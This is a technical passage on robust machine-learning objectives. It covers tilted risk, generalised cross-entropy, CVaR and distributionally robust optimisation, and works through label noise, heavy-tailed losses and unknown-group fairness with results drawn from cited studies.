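The Huber loss works less well when features are corrupted. In a second test, Li and colleagues corrupted 5% of 100 training examples of California house prices, multiplying the features by 100 and the targets by 10,000. The error rose from 0.77 to 239 under ERM and to 163 under the Huber loss, but stayed at 0.75 under tilting. A linear model's gradient on an example is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by the features. The Huber loss bounds that derivative, but features that are 100 times too large can still produce a huge step. But simple checks on the data would catch errors this crude.

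### Tilting and generalised cross-entropy

Image classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. When t is negative, the tilting factor exp(tℓ) equals p^|t|. At t = −2, an example with p = 0.9 has 81 times the weight of one with p = 0.1.

This makes negative tilt closely related to generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a popular noise-robust loss that Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018. GCE is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. The average GCE and the tilted risk at t = −q both fall exactly when the average of p^q rises, so on a fixed dataset the same model minimises both. Apart from an additive constant, GCE is the logarithm-free version of tilting that Yıldırım and colleagues proposed for data arriving one example at a time.

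The two still behave differently during training. An untrained model with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01. At q = 1, GCE multiplies every cross-entropy gradient by that probability, so learning starts slowly. Tilted weights sum to 1, so they all start close to 1/n and training begins much like ERM.

At t = −1, or q = 1, there is an argument for discounting that needs none of the three assumptions. Suppose there are K classes, and each label has probability η of changing to one of the others at random. If the model gives the true class probability p, the expected probability of the recorded label is

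(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)/(K − 1).

This increases with p as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. So over the whole population, the model that gives the highest average probability to the noisy labels also gives the highest to the true labels.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because it concerns the population, and a large network can still raise p to nearly 1 for every wrong label in a finite training set. Networks are also hard to train with losses that have this property. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, tested a normalised form of cross-entropy that has it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached 29.5% accuracy with clean labels, compared with 71.4% for ordinary cross-entropy.

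### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Li and colleagues also tested tilting on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. They lowered t steadily from 0 to −2 during training. They compared tilting with methods including MentorNet, in which a second network learns to weight the examples. The version of MentorNet below also used 5,000 images with clean labels.

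| Training method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 71.9% | 28.4% |
| GCE | 80.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| MentorNet with clean images | 80.0% | 76.3% | 46.1% |
| Tilting, t from 0 to −2 | 79.5% | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| ERM, clean examples only | 82.8% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

At 80% noise, tilting closed about a third of the gap between ERM and training on the clean examples alone, compared with five-sixths in the regression. The shortage of clean data explains little of the remaining gap, since training on only the clean fifth reached 79.2%.

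More likely, the network memorised some of the wrong labels. Once it gives a wrong label a probability of 0.95, that label's weight at t = −2 is 90% of the maximum, so tilting barely reduces its influence. The defence therefore depends on the network learning correct patterns before it memorises wrong labels. According to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), earlier studies found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise, and many methods keep only small-loss examples for this reason.

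The loss can become worse at separating clean labels from wrong ones as training continues. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tested this separation with a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.49 after 10 passes through the data to 0.29 after 60. Hu and Ma found a similar pattern in test accuracy on CIFAR-100, where networks trained with GCE improved quickly, then stalled or got worse in several noise settings.

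Giving large losses less weight can keep mislabelled examples distinguishable from clean ones if it starts early enough in training. In *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025) developed ANTIDOTE, which looks for the weighting within a divergence ball that makes the average loss smallest. With a KL ball, this is negative tilt with a t that adjusts during training. The radius limits how much data the method can ignore. Ignoring a fraction r while weighting the rest equally requires a radius of log(1/(1 − r)), or 0.51 for 40% of the data. Another version uses a different divergence and drops every example above a moving loss threshold, much like trimming. In their test of that version on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, the losses of clean and mislabelled images moved further apart between the 50th and 200th passes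 through the data.

Starting training with a strongly negative t can reinforce chance differences between examples. An untrained network may happen to give one example's label a probability of 0.2 and another's 0.1. At t = −2, the first example then gets four times the weight of the second. Li and colleagues lowered t gradually, which gives the network time to learn something first. Their 2023 theory does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for this schedule is experimental.

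### Discounting annotators instead of examples

Tilting works much better when the dataset records who supplied each label. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. They applied a tilt of −2 to each annotator's average loss, so all of an annotator's labels gained or lost weight together. Accuracy reached 82.5%, as high as when training only on labels from the 20 reliable annotators. An earlier method designed for unreliable annotators scored 77.7% in the same setting.

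The share of random labels was again 80%, yet tilting individual examples had reached only 45.5%. The networks differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. Averaging explains most of it, because a single clean image can easily have a larger loss than a mislabelled one, but such differences largely cancel out over several hundred images. A network would also have to memorise a large share of an annotator's random labels before that annotator looked reliable.

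A second simulation used less extreme annotators. Four of them assigned random labels to 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of their images, and a fifth always gave a wrong label. Tilting did better than dropping either the fifth annotator or the worst two, and nearly as well as training on all the clean labels. The method could fail with real annotators in ways these simulations did not test. For example, an expert who receives only the hardest cases would also have a high average loss.

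### Errors that form a pattern

Tilting succeeded with 80% random targets because the errors were unrelated to each other. Errors that follow a common pattern are much harder to handle, even when there are fewer of them. Suppose a model must predict one number from 100 records. Eighty contain true values spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the other 20 contain 99, a code for a missing measurement.

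| Objective | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Squared error (ERM) | 19.8 |
| Absolute error | about 1.25 |
| Tilted squared error, t = −0.05 | 0 |
| Tilted squared error, t = −2 | 99 |

At t = −2, the tilted risk is lower at the answer 99 (0.80) than at the answer 0 (1.15). A tilt this strong gives little weight to records more than about one unit from the answer, so in effect it favors the tightest cluster, and more records lie at 99 than around any true value. A weaker tilt gives weight to the whole spread of true values and ignores the code 99. Li and colleagues saw the same failure in regression and classification examples with two-dimensional data. When 40% or 80% of the points were errors with a structure of their own, tilting at a negative t fitted the errors.

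In image data, structured errors usually arise from confusion between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Hu and Ma compared such confusions with random errors on CIFAR-10. With 40% of labels wrong at random, GCE scored 82.3% and cross-entropy 58.1%. When labels were instead switched to particular other classes at a rate of 40%, GCE scored 72.8% and cross-entropy 73.6%. In Birrell and Ebrahimi's test with the same kind and rate of noise, ANTIDOTE scored 84.6% and cross-entropy 75.3%. Giving large losses less weight can therefore still help when classes are confused, at least while most labels in each class are correct.

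Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, measured how well the loss identifies wrong labels on photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. They kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. The loss distributions of clean and mislabelled images overlapped by 53% with 20% random label errors, and by 61% with 40% label errors between similar diagnoses. They conclude that selecting images by loss fails fundamentally in this setting.

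Their selection test supports a milder conclusion, that small losses are good evidence of a correct label, but large losses are much weaker evidence of a wrong one when the errors have a structure. With 40% random errors, 95% of the labels were correct among the 39% of images with the smallest losses, compared with 60% for a random choice. With 40% confusions, 82% were correct in a selection of similar size, and 68% when the selection grew to about 60% of the images.

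Some wrong labels never have a large loss. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded images and had a group of classifiers label the results. In one example, an image of a dog lost so much contrast that the dog resembled a black cat. The label "cat" is wrong, but a good model would also predict it from the degraded image. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods that rely on small losses, failed on some of these datasets. They did not fail in the same ways when unreliable labellers made errors at similar rates, so the structure of the noise can matter as much as its rate.

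### Valid examples with large losses

Models could do without their high-loss examples when errors were random and spread evenly over the data, but this fails when the largest losses belong to rare but valid cases. In Yıldırım and colleagues' simple artificial test, negative tilt missed about half of the rare-class cases. The damage was worse on Li and Wang's skin-lesion data, where the largest class had more than 50 times as many images as the smallest. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which picks small-loss examples for the other to learn from. With 40% label confusions, it classified 68% of test images correctly but missed every case of three of the rarer diagnoses.

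Accuracy averaged over the eight diagnoses shows what discarding examples cost:

| Labels | Cross-entropy | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| 40% random errors | 45.4% | 50.5% |
| 40% confusions | 53.6% | 35.1% |

The first row is the clearest test of whether the model can do without the excluded data, because there were no errors to remove. Accuracy still fell by five points. Co-Teaching excludes examples completely, while negative tilt only reduces their weight, so tilting may do less damage. The collapse did not occur on blood-cell images, where the imbalance was milder.

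One remedy is to compare losses only within a class. Li and colleagues tested this on a two-class dataset. They removed examples of the rarer class until the other was 20 times as common, then shuffled 30% of the labels. They used a tilt of −2 within each class to reduce the effect of wrong labels and a positive tilt across the classes to protect the rare one. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% for ERM, 32.4% for GCE and 77.8% for the double tilt, which also had the best overall accuracy of the three, at 90.0%. The method uses the recorded labels to define the classes, so it could work poorly if most examples labelled as the rare class didn't belong to it. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a separate threshold for each class in methods that select examples. Together with two other changes, this improved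 results on medical images with real label errors.

### Results on real annotation errors

Most of the experiments so far used artificial noise, but several newer tests use datasets whose labels already contained errors. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain mistakes by human annotators, WebVision consists of images collected from the web, and Clothing1M has about a million clothing photographs with noisy labels. The 2025 rows below come from Birrell and Ebrahimi, who introduced the ANTIDOTE loss. The 2026 rows come from Hu and Ma, who designed two losses that, unlike cross-entropy, stay bounded as p approaches zero.

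| Dataset | Year | Cross-entropy | GCE | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 2026 | 61.8% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 2025 | 55.5% | 56.7% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | 2026 | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| WebVision | 2025 | 66.1% | 62.0% | 72.1% |
| WebVision | 2026 | 65.5% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| Clothing1M | 2026 | 68.0% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

Giving large losses less weight still competes with other ways of changing the loss function. ANTIDOTE, the closest of these methods to negative tilt, beat every other loss in its comparison, and on WebVision it came within a tenth of a point of the best 2026 result. It also adds little training time, taking 33 minutes and 52 seconds on CIFAR-100 compared with 33 minutes and 28 seconds for cross-entropy. However, small differences between losses are unreliable. GCE scored eight points higher on WebVision in one study than in the other,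 and in each study the researchers' own loss scored best. The 2025 figures for CIFAR-100N also come from the best pass through the data, so they don't show any memorisation later in training.

Changing the loss alone no longer gives the highest accuracy. When Birrell and Ebrahimi added techniques such as training two networks together and treating suspect images as unlabelled, ANTIDOTE's accuracy on CIFAR-100N rose from 62.2% to 72.3%, a larger gain than came from the choice of loss. DivideMix, which splits the data by loss and uses similar techniques, reached 71.1%.

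Label noise remains difficult to handle in medical images. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on seven medical datasets and found that performance dropped substantially under heavy noise and under real annotation errors. Li and Wang found that the best method depended on the type of error. With 40% random errors, a method that holds a network to its earlier predictions scored 55.6%, and one that keeps an example only if a simpler model predicts its recorded label scored 51.9%. With 40% confusions, the first method scored 53.3% and the second 56.7%. With 20% confusions, the best of the eight methods they compared scored 62.0% and ordinary cross-entropy scored 61.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

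## Heavy-tailed losses: what a finite sample can guarantee

In insurance and finance, rare disasters can account for much of the true average loss. How well a training objective can estimate their effect from a finite sample depends on the moments of the loss. The moment of order r is the average of the loss raised to the power r, and a heavy-tailed loss has infinite higher moments.

The Pareto distribution is a standard example. Suppose the chance of a loss above x is x^(−1.5) for every x of at least 1. One loss in 1,000 then exceeds 100, and one in a million exceeds 10,000. The mean is 3, but every moment of order 1.5 or more is infinite, so the variance is infinite too.

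### Which moments each objective needs

| Objective | What must be finite | Value for the Pareto loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted risk, t = −1 | Nothing, if losses are never negative | 1.66 |
| ERM | Mean | 3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | Mean | 13.9 |
| Worst case in a chi-squared ball | Second moment | Infinite |
| Worst case in a KL ball | Average of exp(s × loss) for some s > 0 | Infinite |
| Tilted risk, any t > 0 | Average of exp(t × loss) | Infinite |

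Worst-case objectives differ in how much probability they let move onto extreme losses. In one Pareto distribution, losses above a million have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 3,000 to the expected loss, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is only 0.013. A similar shift further out in the tail can add more with a smaller divergence, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite for a KL ball of any positive radius.

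The chi-squared divergence of that change is 500. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.75 would allow a probability of only about 4 in 100,000, which adds 116. But this amount also grows without limit further into the tail, because the variance is infinite. CVaR at α = 0.1 can multiply a probability by at most ten, which adds about 0.03 here and less further into the tail.

Positive tilt can also fail on much lighter tails. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the tilted risk is 1.39 at t = 0.5 and infinite for t ≥ 1. If losses have an upper limit, the tilted risk is finite for every positive t.

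The problem is hard to see in training because the tilted risk of a finite sample is finite. Among 1,000 Pareto losses, the largest is typically about 130, and the tilted risk at t = 1 is about 120. Among a million, both are typically about 13,000. The objective then depends more on the sample size than on the quality of the model.

With negative tilt, exp(t × loss) lies between 0 and 1, so its average is always finite. The coin game has an infinite expected loss, but its tilted risk at t = −1 is 2.63. The expected loss cannot be inferred from the tilted risk, so using negative tilt to estimate the mean also requires a moment condition.

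### Negative tilt as a soft cap

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, bounded the gap between the mean and the tilted risk. They assume that the average of loss^(1+λ) is at most some number M, where the moment exponent λ is between 0 and 1. A value of λ = 1 means a finite variance, and smaller values allow heavier tails. For the Pareto loss, λ can be any number below 0.5. When t is negative,

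0 ≤ mean − R(t) ≤ |t|^λ × M.

The upper bound on the gap follows from the fact that exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x^(1+λ) for any positive x. Setting x = |t| × loss and taking the average, we find that the average of exp(t × loss) is at most 1 − |t| × mean + |t|^(1+λ) × M. Since log(1 + u) is at most u, the logarithm of that average is at most −|t| × mean + |t|^(1+λ) × M. Dividing by t, which is negative, reverses the inequality and gives the bound. The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality.

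| Tilt t | Tilted risk of the Pareto loss | Gap below the mean of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.66 | 1.34 |
| −0.1 | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| −0.01 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| −0.001 | 2.89 | 0.11 |

The bound is loose. At t = −0.01, the most favourable λ gives 1.88, six times the true gap.

Weakening the tilt reduces this bias but makes the estimate more sensitive to an unlucky sample. For example, a loss might be 1,357 once in 50,000 cases and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is 0.027 and the average of loss^1.5 is 1. The large loss appears in about 2% of samples of 1,000, and the sample mean is then 1.357, fifty times the true mean. The tilted risk of that sample at t = −0.01 is 0.10. Capping every loss at 100 and taking the plain average also gives 0.10, because a weak negative tilt acts as a soft cap at about 1/|t|.

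One example can therefore change the estimate by roughly 1/(n|t|), while the bias is at most of order |t|^λ. The two are in balance when |t| is about n^(−1/(1+λ)), and the total error then has order

n^(−λ/(1+λ)).

This rate is the usual n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite and n^(−1/3) when λ = 0.5. Aminian and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, the bound holds with high probability for all models in a finite collection at once. The mean loss of the model with the lowest tilted risk then exceeds the best model's by at most twice the bound. They leave positive tilt with unbounded losses as an open problem.

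For 10,000 examples, the formula gives a tilt of about −0.01 at λ = 1 and −0.002 at λ = 0.5, up to constants that depend on the scale of the loss. The experiments with random labels could use a far stronger tilt of −2 because most of their large losses came from wrong labels.

### What outliers add to the error

Outliers add a further term to the bound. In the version of Aminian and colleagues, who also use the bound to choose t, the term is

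(V/t²) × [exp(|t|K₁) − exp(|t|K₀)] / (K₁ − K₀).

V is the total-variation distance, defined here as the sum of the absolute differences between the clean and contaminated probabilities. With a contamination fraction ε, V is at most 2ε. K₀ is M^(1/(1+λ)) for the clean data, and K₁ is the same quantity for the contaminated data.

They describe V/t² as the cost of the shift and conclude that a stronger tilt reduces it while increasing the other terms in the bound. But the rest of the expression also depends on t. With 10% outliers, K₀ = 1 and K₁ = 2, the full term is:

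| Tilt t | Contamination term |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.93 |
| −2 | 2.36 |
| −4 | 36.6 |

For weak tilts, the robustness term behaves like V/|t|, so the described trade-off exists there. Beyond a moderate tilt, the exponentials dominate, and a stronger tilt makes the robustness term itself worse.

This exponential growth comes more from the proof than from tilting. In Huber's contamination model, the average of exp(t × loss) over the contaminated data is at least 1 − ε times the clean average, because outliers cannot contribute a negative amount. Outliers can raise a model's tilted risk by at most log(1/(1 − ε))/|t|, however large their losses. With 10% outliers this is 0.105/|t|, which falls as the tilt gets stronger. The published term also requires a moment bound on the outliers. If a tenth of the records have losses of a million, K₁ exceeds 200,000 at λ = 0.5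 and the term is useless at any ordinary tilt.

Under strong negative tilt, a bad model can have a low tilted risk because it fits the outliers. If a fraction ε of the records are outliers and a model has zero loss on them, its tilted risk is at most log(1/ε)/|t|, however large its losses on the other records. In the earlier example with 20% of records coded as 99, this bound is log(5)/2 = 0.80 at t = −2, which is why the answer 99 had a lower tilted risk than the answer 0. At t = −0.05 the bound is 32, while the tilted risk of the answer 0 is at most about 13.

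Under heavy tails, the trade-off is therefore mainly between outlier error and bias. Balancing ε/|t| against |t|^λ × M gives a tilt of magnitude about (ε/M)^(1/(1+λ)) and an error of order ε^(λ/(1+λ)). With ε = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and M = 1, the tilt is about −0.05 and each of the two errors is about 0.2, regardless of how much data is collected.

### CVaR multiplies the error by 1/α

CVaR estimates have the same dependence on sample size, multiplied by 1/α. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, consider the model with the lowest CVaR on the training data. They bound how far its true CVaR can exceed the best available by a constant times

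(1/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × (d log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where d measures how flexible the class of models is. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on α, M and n, apart from logarithmic factors, so no other training method could improve the rate without stronger assumptions. The proof uses distributions in which large losses are so rare that n examples seldom reveal which model avoids them. Most of the worst fraction α then consists of zeros, and CVaR equals the mean divided by α. Any error in the mean is divided by α too.

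The rate determines how much more data a developer would need:

| Moment exponent λ | To halve the error | To keep the same error at α = 0.1 as under ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

The last column overstates the difficulty if a developer cares about relative error, because CVaR is larger than the mean. For the Pareto loss, the relative error depends on αn, the number of examples in the tail. At α = 0.1, ten times the data is therefore enough to estimate CVaR with the same relative error as the mean.

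Mulumudi and colleagues also state how the error depends on the desired confidence, and this part does not hold for the plain training objective. For a single model, they claim that with probability 1 − δ the sample CVaR exceeds the true value by at most

(2/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × (log(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

The formula fails for a loss that is 1,357 once in 50,000 cases, with n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. It allows an excess of at most 3.5 with 99% confidence, but the excess is at least 13.3 in 2% of samples. The paper's appendix cites the formula's dependence on δ as a known result without deriving it for an ordinary average. The rate in n still holds at any fixed confidence level, but the error grows as a power of 1/δ, not as log(1/δ). The bound for a finite collection of models has the same flaw, because it applies the single-model formula to each model at a stricter confidence level.

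A second version of the method does achieve the logarithmic dependence. It caps each loss at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), which is 100 in this example, and then minimises CVaR as usual. Gradient methods still work on the capped loss, but a developer has to guess M and λ.

### Error in the threshold

CVaR training must also estimate the threshold η that separates the worst fraction α of losses from the rest. Mulumudi and colleagues split the error in CVaR into the error in averaging the losses above the true threshold, which has order n^(−λ/(1+λ)), and the error from using an estimated threshold. The second error shrinks about as fast as 1/n when a reasonable share of losses lies close to the threshold, but its rate can be nearly as slow as 1/√n when very few do.

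They call the second part essential under heavy tails, but by their rates it is the smaller part in large samples, since the first never shrinks faster than 1/√n. An error in η has little effect on CVaR because η minimises the formula, which is nearly flat around its minimum.

The threshold η can still jump. Suppose 90% of losses are 0, 10% are 10, and α = 0.1. If 9% of the losses in a sample are 10, the best η is 0 and the CVaR is 9; if 11% are, both are 10. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes in the data can cause such jumps whenever almost no losses lie near the threshold, and they treat these jumps as the main source of instability in the trained model. But a jump in the threshold need not cause one in the model. In this example, the total weight on the losses of 10 rises only from 90% to 100%.

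### One observation can change the chosen model

Under heavy tails, a single observation can determine which of two models has the lower CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example where slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of the observations are zero and the rest are positive with a heavy tail. Model A's loss equals the observation. Model B's loss is also zero when the observation is zero, and it is slightly higher than A's when the observation is positive, except between n and 2n, where it is much lower.

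With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, a sample might contain 90 positive observations. Suppose B's loss is 1 higher than A's on each of them, minus 500 if the observation is between 1,000 and 2,000. If one of the 90 is in that range, B's total loss is 410 lower than A's and training picks B. If that observation is replaced by a zero, B's total loss is 89 higher and training picks A, the better model in the population.

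The probability of a sample like this is at least of order n^(−λ)/(log n)², which falls much more slowly as n grows than it would for bounded losses. It can still be small, since with λ = 0.5 and the tail used in the proof, roughly one in 24,000 samples of size 1,000 contains such an observation.

This construction demonstrates a problem that CVaR and ERM share when losses are unbounded and heavy-tailed, although the paper presents it as a weakness of CVaR that ERM does not have. Since at least 90% of the losses are zero, the CVaR of each model is its average loss divided by α. ERM would therefore choose the same model as CVaR on both samples, so its choice would change too. The range in which B does better also moves with n, so the result describes a different pair of losses at each sample size.

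### Medians of block averages

One remedy is to replace the average with a median of averages. If the sample with one loss of 1,357 and 999 zeros is split at random into ten blocks of 100, nine blocks average 0 and one averages 13.57. The median is therefore 0, while the true mean is 0.027.

Mulumudi and colleagues combine this idea with a cap on the losses:

1. Shuffle the data and split them into blocks of equal size.
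2. For each candidate model and threshold η, compute η + max(loss − η, 0)/α for every example, and cut off values above a cap B.
3. Average the capped values within each block and take the median over the blocks.
4. Choose the model and threshold with the lowest median.

The median is enough when the outliers are fewer than half the number of blocks. If a fixed share of a large dataset is bad, nearly every block contains outliers, and the cap has to limit their effect. With a contamination fraction ε below one half, the error is of order

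(1/α) × [(d log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ)) + ε^(λ/(1+λ))],

for a fixed M. The guarantee assumes that whoever corrupts the data does not know how the shuffle will come out. The second term does not shrink with more data, and it has the same exponent as the error of negative tilt under contamination.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If the true loss is always 0 and 0.1% of the records change to 100, the mean becomes 0.1 and CVaR at α = 0.1 becomes 1. The changed data still satisfy the moment condition with λ = 0.5 and M = 1, so we can't use the assumptions to identify the new records as false.

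The method is hard to use for training because a median of convex functions need not be convex, so gradient descent loses its usual guarantee. Mulumudi and colleagues instead describe a version that tries every point on a grid of models and thresholds. For a model with ten parameters in a ball of radius 1 and a spacing of 0.1, their bound on the grid's size is 21¹⁰ models, or about 17 trillion, before counting thresholds. This search is infeasible for a neural network with millions of parameters. The best cap also depends on M, λ and ε, which a developer rarely knows.

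Estimating the CVaR of one fixed set of losses is much easier because only the threshold must be found. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) applies medians of block averages to portfolio losses over time, where extreme days are common and successive days are not independent. The blocks also protect the estimate against data errors and flash crashes, provided these affect only a limited number of blocks. For training on dependent data, Mulumudi and colleagues find that if the dependence fades quickly enough, the rate for CVaR is the same but with n replaced by n/log n.

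### Modelling the whole distribution first

Another approach is to estimate the full distribution of outcomes and calculate CVaR from it, instead of training a model to minimise CVaR directly. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, compared these approaches for choosing between two medical treatments. Their method estimates the distribution of each patient's outcome under each treatment, then picks the treatment with the higher CVaR, which here is the average of the lowest outcomes because higher outcomes are better.

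The table gives the average outcome in the worst quarter of cases on simulated data. The direct method was trained at α = 0.25. The kernel method estimates a distribution from similar patients, and the forest method does so with an ensemble of decision trees.

| Simulation | Direct CVaR | Kernel | Forest | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient features differ between training and test | −0.57 | −0.32 | Not tested | −0.14 |
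| Heavy-tailed noise in training only | −0.55 | −0.11 | Not tested | −0.02 |
| Linear effect, normal noise | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Nonlinear effect, normal noise | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Heavy-tailed noise throughout | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.24 |

Modelling the distribution was clearly more stable than direct training in the first two simulations, which had only 200 training patients. With 1,000 patients and normal noise, the result depended on the estimator, and the kernel method did worse than direct training. Fang and colleagues recommend the forest as the default estimator.

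In the first two simulations, the direct method achieved a better average over the worst 10% of outcomes when trained at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.1. The noise did not depend on the treatment, so the same rule was best at every α, and training at a larger α used more of the data to find it.

The simulations with heavy-tailed noise are a weaker test of the theory than they may appear, because their extreme values were unusually good outcomes, whereas the bounds above concern extreme losses. When the noise was heavy-tailed throughout, quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the outcome, also beat both approaches, reaching 1.24. The simulation's linear form suited it, however.

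The differences were small on data from an HIV trial with 1,046 participants, where the outcome was the change in CD4 count, a measure of immune health. The average over the worst quarter was −105.4 with the forest and −108.0 with direct CVaR training, and each figure varied by about 20 between random splits of the data. The overall average was lower with the forest rule, at 45.0 compared with 52.9.

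## Shifts between groups when group labels are missing

Giving large losses more weight is most attractive when a developer suspects that a model fails some group but can't tell which examples belong to it. Many services never ask users for demographic details, and Hashimoto and colleagues note that developers often don't know in advance which groups need protection. Without group labels, a developer can't compute a group's average loss but can still see the loss on each example. If the model serves a group badly, some of that group's examples must have large losses.

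### A guarantee for every group above a minimum size

If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed CVaR at level α. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any threshold η, every loss ℓ is at most η + max(ℓ − η, 0).
2. Averaging over the m examples in the group shows that its average loss is at most η + (1/m) × [the sum of max(ℓ − η, 0) over the group].
3. Extending the sum to all n examples can only increase it. So can replacing 1/m with 1/(αn), because m is at least αn. The result is the expression that CVaR minimises over η, and the inequality holds for every η, including the best one.

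Lowering CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group with at least 10% of the data, even if the developer doesn't know what the groups are. For a smaller group with share p, the bound is α/p times the CVaR if losses are never negative.

The ceiling also covers parts of groups that are large enough, while methods built on fixed groups may not. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that leading methods performed very poorly on standard benchmarks when the examples inside a minority group changed between training and testing. Splitting the same data differently was enough to cause this. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also treats changes inside groups as a source of uncertainty that group DRO does not account for.

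The bound's usefulness depends on which examples have the largest losses. Suppose that 10 of 100 examples form a minority, each with a loss of 1. If the other 90 all have a loss of 0.2, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1, which equals the minority's average, and training concentrates on the minority. If instead 10 of the 90 have a loss of 5 and the other 80 have a loss of 0, CVaR is 5. All of it comes from the majority, whose average loss is 0.56, and training ignores the minority. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to work best when losses differ more between groups than within them.

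They used a chi-squared ball, which gives a similar guarantee and did better in their tests than other divergences. Their radius is (1/α − 1)²/2, but (1/α − 1)/2 would be enough, because that is the divergence of a weighting spread evenly over a fraction α of the data. At α = 0.1, the two radii are 40.5 and 4.5. The larger ball protects groups down to about 1.2% of the data, far below the 10% the developer specified.

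### Users who leave a service that fails them

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted the guarantee so that badly served groups would not shrink with every round of retraining. In their model, a group's retention rate falls as its loss rises. The group's expected size in the next round is its current size times that rate, plus a fixed number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, a fair starting point is unstable under ERM. Two equal groups have the true values −1 and 1, the loss is squared error, and a fraction exp(−loss) of each group stays each round. ERM predicts 0, which gives both groups the same loss. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards its value, and that group keeps more of its users. Near the fair point, the imbalance grows by about 10% per round, and eventually the model predicts one group's value and is wrong for the other.

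Keeping the worst group's loss low enough prevents this. Suppose no group retains more than 90% of its users per round, and a group that now has more than 10% of all users supplies 20% of the newcomers. By the paper's formula, that group's share stays above 10% as long as it retains at least 80% of its users. DRO helps by limiting the loss. To check the condition, though, a developer would need to know how loss affects retention, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this is hard in practice.

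In their classification simulation, accuracy on the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ERM in most runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%. They had set DRO to protect groups with at least 20% of the data, but it still reached 75% accuracy on a group with 1% of the data.

They also tested text autocompletion, training ERM and DRO models on 366,361 tweets with five different proportions of African-American and Standard American English. A thousand workers recruited on Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets with the help of one model, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the other tweets.

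The researchers used real participants but simulated their departures and assigned the dialects at random. Participants' comments also suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so some of the gain may reflect a mismatch between the training loss and what users like.

Hashimoto and colleagues warned against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss examples it emphasizes may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

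### Worse results on real data

In Zhai and colleagues' 2021 experiments on COMPAS, CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ERM until the researchers deleted high-loss records. The problem returned when they flipped labels. On the original data, the worst-case losses fell steadily while accuracy fluctuated, so the optimiser was working, but a lower worst-case loss did not mean better predictions.

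On COMPAS, too, a worst-case objective had almost no gap to close, because ERM scored 69.3% on average and 68.8% on the worst of the four overlapping demographic groups.

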